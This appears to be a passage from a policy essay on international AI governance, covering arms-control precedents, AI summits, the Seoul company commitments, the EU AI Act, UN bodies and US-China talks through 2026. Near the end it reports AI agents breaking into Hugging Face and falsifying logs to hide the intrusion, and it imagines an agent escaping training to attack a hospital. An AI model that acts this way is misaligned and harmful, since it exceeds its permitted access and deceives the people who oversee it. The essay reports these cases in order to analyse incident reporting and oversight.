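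The Biological Weapons Convention didn't provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Some of its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, one of the dangers that had led Berg and his colleagues to ask for a pause. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the real cause only in 1992.

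Many Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. According to Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), one reason was that Nixon's officials saw little military use for germ weapons when the country already had nuclear ones. American restraint is therefore weak evidence that the treaty worked. The treaty may still have discouraged other countries, since no government today openly claims a right to such weapons.

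The treaty interfered little with the growth of civil biotechnology, but that growth made compliance harder to check, because a vaccine plant can look much like one that makes weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and defence research without catching determined cheats.

### What the successes share

| Agreement | Age of the technology | Who was ahead | Could others check? | What happened to competition | Rival explanation |
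|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, 1944 | 41 years | United States | Yes, when aircraft landed abroad | It continued, though airlines fixed fares | Nobody gains from unsafe flying |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | 11 months | United States, with a monopoly | Only through inspections that Moscow feared | Arms race | Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 9 years | Unclear | Partly, by watching from outside | The Moon race continued, as hasty as before | Bombs in orbit had little military value |
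| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Decades, but gene splicing was brand new | Unclear | No | Civil industry grew, and so did a secret weapons programme | Nuclear powers had little need of germs |
| Asilomar, 1975 | About 3 years | A few American laboratories | Partly, through grants | A new industry grew | Small community, small danger |

The Chicago Convention, Asilomar and the Outer Space Treaty all let the parties keep competing for what they most wanted. Airlines could still compete for routes, biologists for discoveries and the superpowers for the Moon. The Baruch Plan would have taken away what countries were competing for, and the Biological Weapons Convention banned a weapon that one of its most powerful members wanted, with no means of checking. The age of the technology doesn't explain these outcomes, since the Baruch Plan came soonest and failed, while the Chicago Convention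 came after four decades of flying and did best. These cases favour a minimum safety standard for AI over an agreement to slow down.

There is less support for the idea that easy agreements lead to hard ones. Countries have cooperated successfully on technical standards for eighty years without reaching a worldwide agreement on air routes. The superpowers did agree to limit missiles in 1972, after the Outer Space Treaty, but by then their forces were roughly equal and their satellites could count missile silos. Those conditions may explain the missile limits better than any trust the treaty had built.

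Five selected, famous cases can't establish a general law. Several possible causes of success appear together in them, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even their detailed history of the Baruch Plan as a single observation, and they advise readers to study how people made decisions more than how things turned out. But precedents can be useful even where they don't fit, since, as Hatz points out, we learn something by discovering that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

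The small number of frontier AI developers looks encouraging, since they could all meet in one room, as the biologists did at Asilomar. But those biologists had no shareholders, and most depended on public money. A small group may not be essential, though. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation was able to attract 52 signatory states because each gained from the rules even if it was far behind in aviation.

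Military value is a much bigger obstacle. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point beyond which more capable AI stops being useful. An agreement to give up capability would therefore face the same problem as the Baruch Plan. Rules against AI agents that escape their operators' control are more like air safety rules, because no army benefits from a system that ignores its orders. But an army might still resent the months testing takes.

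A government could treat models that foreign companies sell in its market a little like airliners, refusing untested ones and, following Article 33, accepting another country's tests if they met a common minimum. Models that a laboratory keeps to itself are easier to hide, as the Soviet germ programme was. Even a rival's general progress is hard to judge. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that nothing so simple works for AI, pointing to the surprise over DeepSeek's cheap models.

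AI also changes faster than any of these technologies did. The Chicago Convention allows for change by keeping its technical rules in annexes, which ICAO's council can amend by a two-thirds vote without a new treaty. A state that can't follow a new standard must tell the others how its practice differs. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement, but it would need to be faster. A new aviation standard typically takes about two years to adopt, and a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period.

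## What multilateral AI agreements have changed

Since 2019, governments have produced many declarations on AI, a treaty and several new bodies. No international AI agreement works like the Chicago Convention, which lets a state turn away foreign aircraft that fall below a common minimum standard. Many of these efforts changed only what governments say, but they affect the race only if they change what frontier developers do, for instance by getting one to test a model for longer, show it to outsiders or hold it back.

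### Principles that cost nothing

In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. Thirty-six of them were members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The principles called for AI that respects human rights, works transparently and stays safe throughout its life. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. Both agreements came early, about three and a half years before ChatGPT was released.

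The OECD's AI principles were easy to endorse because a government can support "robust, secure and safe" AI without deciding how many weeks a developer must spend on tests. The principles mostly influenced vocabulary. The OECD's definition of an AI system, revised in 2023, became the basis for the definitions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty. Negotiators need to agree on what a rule covers, but no developer is known to have delayed a model because of the OECD.

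### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, 28 countries and the European Union signed its declaration. The signatories, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration was not binding, but four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. But by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

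The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to setting a minimum safety standard. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk. Their examples included helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields. China did not sign. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

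The 2025 Paris AI summit declaration had 61 signatories, including China, India, France and Germany, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

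The organisers had dropped "safety" from the summit's title by the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, and they called the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants in New Delhi worried less about runaway AI than about a handful of American and Chinese companies keeping the benefits. That is a reasonable concern for a country with no frontier developer of its own. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* lists seven pillars in the declaration, and only one is mainly about secure and trustworthy AI. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration. The first official count of endorsers was 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

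The number of signatories tripled while the agreements' focus moved away from catastrophe. Part of the growth came from wider invitations, since Britain had deliberately kept the first summit small. But the pattern also fits Fearon's warning that governments readily sign agreements that they don't expect to have to act on.

Bletchley's scientific work lasted longer than its diplomacy. Governments there commissioned a regular review of the evidence on AI's risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), includes contributions from researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, several American organisations and Beijing-based Concordia AI. Rivals need a shared account of the dangers, among other things, before they can cooperate, but the report cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

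### What the companies promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them. By February 2025, the total had risen to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

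Each company promised to assess its models' risks before release and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model came near one. If the company couldn't bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or release the model. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in their assessments.

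The promise to stop is less strict than it sounds because every company sets its own thresholds. Suppose one developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it helps a novice make a known poison, and another decides that a model is too dangerous only if it helps an expert invent a new one. The second can release a model that the first would have to hold back, and both will have kept their promise. The Seoul ministers' shared thresholds would have held both developers to the same limit.

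*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies that had published a framework. All 12 were Seoul signatories, but none of the three Chinese signatories was among them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit, so the pledge can't account for all 12. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. The pledge probably had the most effect on companies that had lagged behind on safety planning.

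*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Most frameworks didn't give a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, so there is little to trigger the promise to stop. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework.

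No auditor, court or committee has the authority to decide whether a signatory has broken its word. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without prompt details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute ended there. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising that it would pause even if it lacked a significant lead. This may conflict with the promise to stop that it made at Seoul, which didn't depend on its rivals, though Anthropic might argue that the two are compatible.

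### Testing models together

The same summit led to a network of government testing bodies. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, promising a "new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and China has never been one of them.

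The network's joint tests have been modest. In one exercise, published in 2025, members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages and found that the models' safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. In another, members tried out ways of testing AI agents. These exercises improve the tests, but they used models that were already available, so no developer had to wait for the results.

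In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) quotes members describing a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced Britain as the coordinator. Earlier that year, the British member had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name, and the American member had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

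A common safety standard needs common measurement, so the new name is less of a retreat than it looks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt. A tester who gives it one attempt will usually report that it failed, while a tester who gives it ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of seeing it succeed. If a standard barred models that could break in but didn't set the number of attempts, a developer could pass by choosing the tester who allows only one. The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

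Individual institutes have had much more effect on developers than the network has. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

But it came from OpenAI's voluntary arrangement with its own government. An institute that finds a serious problem can advise the developer to wait, but the network gives it no power to enforce that advice. China doesn't belong to the network, which also limits how much trust the tests can build. American companies get no assurance about Chinese models, and Beijing has no reason to accept the network's results as neutral.

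### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI on 17 May 2024. By October 2026 its Framework Convention had 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

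The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. The EU's ratification doesn't count toward those three because the EU isn't a member of the Council, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. The convention then enters into force more than three months after the fifth ratification. If all four countries ratified on 10 January 2027, it would enter into force on 1 May, almost three years after its adoption.

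Even then, it would hardly affect the race. Its main obligations cover public authorities, and each government can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". National defence is outside the treaty, and governments needn't apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems that aren't yet in use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier developer's unreleased models, which may be its most dangerous, could therefore be exempt from most of the treaty.

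The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its own AI Act, so European ratification adds little to what developers already had to do in Europe. The convention could still matter in countries that ratify it and have no such law. American ratification would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in seeking it.

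### European rules for American models

The EU's AI Act binds developers as domestic law does, but 27 countries share it, and it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its offices are. Since August 2025 it has covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, which deal with high-risk uses.

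In the earlier games, a fine that large reduces the payoff for being the only developer to cheat. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could lose €600 million.

A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. These commitments are the best evidence that rules agreed among several countries have affected American developers, because the companies now owe documents to a foreign regulator that can punish them. But much of the material is confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the companies test more thoroughly or just write more reports.

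The Act could also raise safety outside Europe. Companies usually sell much the same model everywhere, and a developer that found a dangerous fault while preparing for European release would struggle to justify selling the faulty version in Brazil. Lawyers call this kind of influence the "Brussels effect", after a 2012 article by the scholar Anu Bradford.

The effect is weaker when time matters. A developer could start selling in the United States after two weeks of tests and wait until week six to enter Europe. It would obey European law without delaying its American launch. Companies can also stay out of the European market, as Meta said in 2024 it would do with a new model that handled images as well as text. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, although its dispute was mainly over privacy law. A developer that cares more about being first to automate research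 than about European customers has the least to lose by entering Europe late.

### What the United Nations can decide

The UN has more members than any of these groups but gave its AI bodies much less power. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted in August without a vote, created a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

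The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any one country. It publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but can't tell governments how to respond. It reviews existing research and has no right to demand a company's internal test results. If developers keep their most alarming findings private, the panel will probably miss them.

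When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States forced a vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Philippine Inquirer reported her saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, so the American objection suggests how hard it would be to create a body that had such authority.

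In its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Its first full report is due in 2027. The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, listed red lines (things AI should never do) among his priorities. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs found emerging agreement: AI's promise and risks, the gap between countries that have computing power and skills and those that don't, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. These areas didn't include red lines or limits on developers.

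The co-chairs wrote that summary themselves, so it commits no government to anything. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will go slightly further. Its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy, which may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

Both bodies are limited to non-military AI, and separate talks on military AI have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, called for responsible military use at The Hague in February 2023. China didn't endorse a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Dozens of countries have endorsed a separate American declaration, first issued in 2023,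 but China and Russia have not. All these texts are voluntary. They cover how armed forces use AI, much as Vaynman and Volpe recommended, but they provide no way to monitor that use and don't limit the speed of frontier development.

### China's organisation

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. By then the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

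In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes how WAICO will work. A council will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Its priorities are to build up members' AI skills, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN. None of these would require developers to test models or admit inspectors. WAICO could take on that kind of oversight later, because its council can set up new bodies.

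SESEC lists 37 members of WAICO, including Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa but no country from the G7 or the EU. Most of the members have limited AI capabilities, and SESEC asks whether they will adopt Chinese standards. That could eventually affect safety, for better or worse, if the standards included tests that models had to pass. The members may care more about access to AI. At WAICO's first meeting, an Iranian official demanded fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models and criticised restrictions on technology, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

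China has invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Washington would find it hard to accept. UA.News describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of AI and chips against China. The EU has joined Pax Silica. The two powers now compete over institutions as well as models, and a country choosing between them may think more about who will sell it chips than about whose safety rules are better.

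### Wide membership or real power

| Effort | Who is missing | Who can check a developer? | Clearest effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | The United States and Britain at Paris | Nobody | A promise of access for government testers |
| Seoul commitments | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Nobody | More companies published safety frameworks |
| Institutes' network | China | Members, if the company agrees | Better tests, but no delayed releases |
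| Framework Convention | China, and every signatory but the EU has yet to ratify | Nobody yet | None so far |
| EU rules | Companies that stay out of the EU | The AI Office | Safety reports to a regulator |
| UN panel and Dialogue | The United States opposes both | Nobody | None so far |
| WAICO | The G7 and the EU | Nobody | None so far |

The groups that include both the United States and China can't require anything, and the one with real enforcement includes neither, as sceptics of early agreement would expect. Slow progress makes the problem worse. By October 2026, the Framework Convention had received only one ratification in 29 months. The UN panel will publish its first full report about four years after the Bletchley summit. The EU moved faster on general-purpose models because it already had legislative institutions and a bill in progress.

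### The case that they still mattered

Defenders of these efforts can cite the Seoul frameworks as evidence that early norms persist and can grow into stricter rules. In 2024 the frameworks were voluntary documents that companies wrote for themselves. The EU's code of practice now asks for something similar, and California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Ignoring its framework would only have embarrassed a company in 2024, but it may now be illegal.

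The EU and California laws can't be credited entirely to the summits. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, well before the Bletchley summit, and California might have legislated anyway. The summits most likely helped by setting a deadline and getting more companies to produce the same kind of document, which lawmakers could then make compulsory. This is a practical contribution, though a smaller one than an international safety standard.

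The agreements also helped create a group of people who can test frontier models. At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced the institutes that have since found faults in these models. Bengio led the Bletchley review and went on to co-chair the UN panel. According to Mila, the research institute he founded in Quebec, the co-chairs described the panel's first report as a common baseline for governments. If governments ever agree to a binding standard, they will already have some tests and experts to run them.

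So far, promises about AI have become binding rules through the laws of individual markets. Supporters of early agreement usually imagine small international agreements building enough trust for larger ones instead. None of these multilateral efforts has yet built that trust between the United States and China, which opened a separate dialogue on AI in September 2026. American developers know that a Chinese rival selling mainly at home can still ignore European and Californian law.

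## What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI, with long gaps, since May 2024. Their governments have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about dangerous incidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. Some of this is known only from remarks to reporters. The agreements don't require developers in either country to test models for longer or release them later.

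| Date | Step | Form | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | No joint text | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Both governments' written accounts | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | American remarks about AI talks | More discussion |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | Announcements by both governments | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
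| 10 November 2026 | Speech by the American treasury secretary | American account only | Nothing yet, though he expects the two sides to share testing methods |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Spoken American accounts | Human involvement in major military action, and "joint guardrails" that nobody has described |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Neither side promised anything, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

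The two presidents went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. Human control had been American policy since 2022, so the new part was China's agreement.

The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could keep it and still let AI scan radar data for incoming missiles, recommend a response and leave its leader four minutes to accept or refuse. Neither country can check what software the other uses for this, but neither has much reason to cheat, because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war on its own. In that respect the promise resembles the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, in which both superpowers gave up something that neither much wanted.

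### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Around that time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he didn't think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead. He wanted to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials may reasonably suspect from these remarks that the United States is using the talks to compete.

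In September, Chinese and US trade negotiators held what China's Commerce Ministry called a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but the two countries had already met in Geneva to discuss AI two years earlier.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 24 September Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later, the governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange by November, according to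 Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, but announced no date for the channel to open.

Bessent suggested the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or criminals. These are sensible subjects for rivals to discuss because neither government gains if terrorists or criminals acquire a biological weapon.

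On 10 November he added a more ambitious one, saying in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two countries to share best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the talks have come to a minimum safety standard, but the two governments can share tests without requiring their companies to run them.

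### "Super intelligence"

The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House says that Xi agreed to the term in September, and it calls the new talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

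Researchers normally reserve "super intelligence" for far more advanced systems, while Bessent uses "SI" for models that hackers already have. The name of the dialogue therefore makes its subject sound narrower and more futuristic than it is. If the two governments promised in a written agreement to report "super intelligence incidents", one might report an ordinary coding agent that broke into a bank, while the other might decide that such an agent didn't count.

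### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its export controls on chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

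The first phrase covers any military decision and the second only major actions, so a drone that chooses and attacks a single truck might break one and not the other. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who has to approve 180 targets in an hour could count as involved, but 20 seconds for each is probably too short to notice a mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He says the Chinese armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than an enemy can. The United States is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons, and announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

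The 2024 promise was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. No written statement after the Shenzhen meeting included the new promise, according to VOA. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side had explained how it would work by 28 November. So far, the new promise rests on an American official's account of a conversation.

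The reported "guardrails" are vaguer still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to a television interview with Trump. He spoke of "joint guardrails" at the White House on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. His statement does not confirm that they have agreed on any guardrails.

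Trump's remark is still a change of tone. On the day he met Xi, he told the Shenzhen summit that he wouldn't allow global regulation. Afterwards he said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The statements may be compatible, since he might not consider a rule between two countries to be global regulation.

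It's unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Officials had expected to hold it at or around the time of the Shenzhen summit, but no public account of a separate meeting had appeared by late November. They may count the presidents' own conversation as that round. The channel doesn't seem to be working yet, since Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still setting it up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs have dominated public discussion of that meeting so far, partly because a trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

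### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent in training at an American company escapes and breaks into a Chengdu hospital's computers. Chinese security staff see an attack coming from American addresses, but they can't tell whether the source is a criminal, a spy agency or a training run gone wrong. Officials in Washington could quickly tell them what it is and how to block it.

The US government can't send that message until the company has told it about the incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Voice of America that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The deadlines would have to be short, because a hospital under attack needs help within minutes. California's law gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours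 even when lives are in imminent danger.

The company also has to know what has happened. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A channel to Beijing would have been no use during that week because OpenAI had nothing to report, so a developer's ability to monitor its own models matters as much as the channel.

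The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In a hypothetical year with 400 break-ins, four of them seriously harmful, Triolo's trigger would produce more than one notice a day, and busy officials might stop reading them. Chan's would produce only four, but each might arrive after the damage. Technical staff could exchange the routine notices and pass the worst cases to their superiors. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

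Triolo suggests that those staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. They would need to be able to judge technical evidence, because the other side may not believe the message. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the attack on the hospital is deliberate. If they believe Washington would call any attack an accident, its message leaves their estimate at 30%. If they believe it would lie about only one in ten deliberate attacks, the message lowers their estimate to about 4%. Logs that Chinese experts could check for themselves might lower it further, as might a record of honest notices about smaller incidents.

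Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Honesty would be harder about attacks, because a government can warn a rival about criminals but won't announce an operation by its own spies.

A notice could reveal what a model can do or help somebody repeat the attack. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A first message might need only the time of the incident, the addresses involved and the steps to stop it. Engineers could discuss the cause later, if their governments allowed it.

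In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement to tell each other at once about any accident or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. An AI channel would therefore be more reliable if technical staff used it every week and could answer without a politician's permission.

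### How much further could they go?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and a country in that position has little desire to freeze the contest. He still thinks the dialogue is of some use in helping both governments understand the risks and trust each other a little more.

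Events since September mostly support him. The understanding on military decisions goes beyond the September announcements, but nobody has written it down. But he could be wrong about the longer term. His argument is about what the two governments want now, and a serious accident could change that quickly, as the break-in at Hugging Face changed what some American companies wanted.

The Chinese analyst Liu Chong argues that the United States and China should agree on how to describe AI's risks before they negotiate rules. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", after which each country would do what it can at home. Their advice looks sound given the dispute over what to call the technology. If the two governments meant different things by "loss of control", they could sign a rule against it and each believe that the other was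 breaking it.

This approach risks delay, because diplomats can spend years on definitions while frontier developers release new models every few months. A common list of reportable incidents might be a good compromise, because officials could define each kind of incident by example and revise the list as new kinds occurred.

### A first step, or a safer race?

Neither government has offered to slow its companies down or accepted any limit on how fast they may develop AI. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said in September that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a Los Angeles Times supplement supplied by Chinese state media.

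Managing incidents also differs from pacing development. The channel would come into use when something had gone wrong, but the runaway research that the pacing letter warned about could go on for months without a break-in to report.

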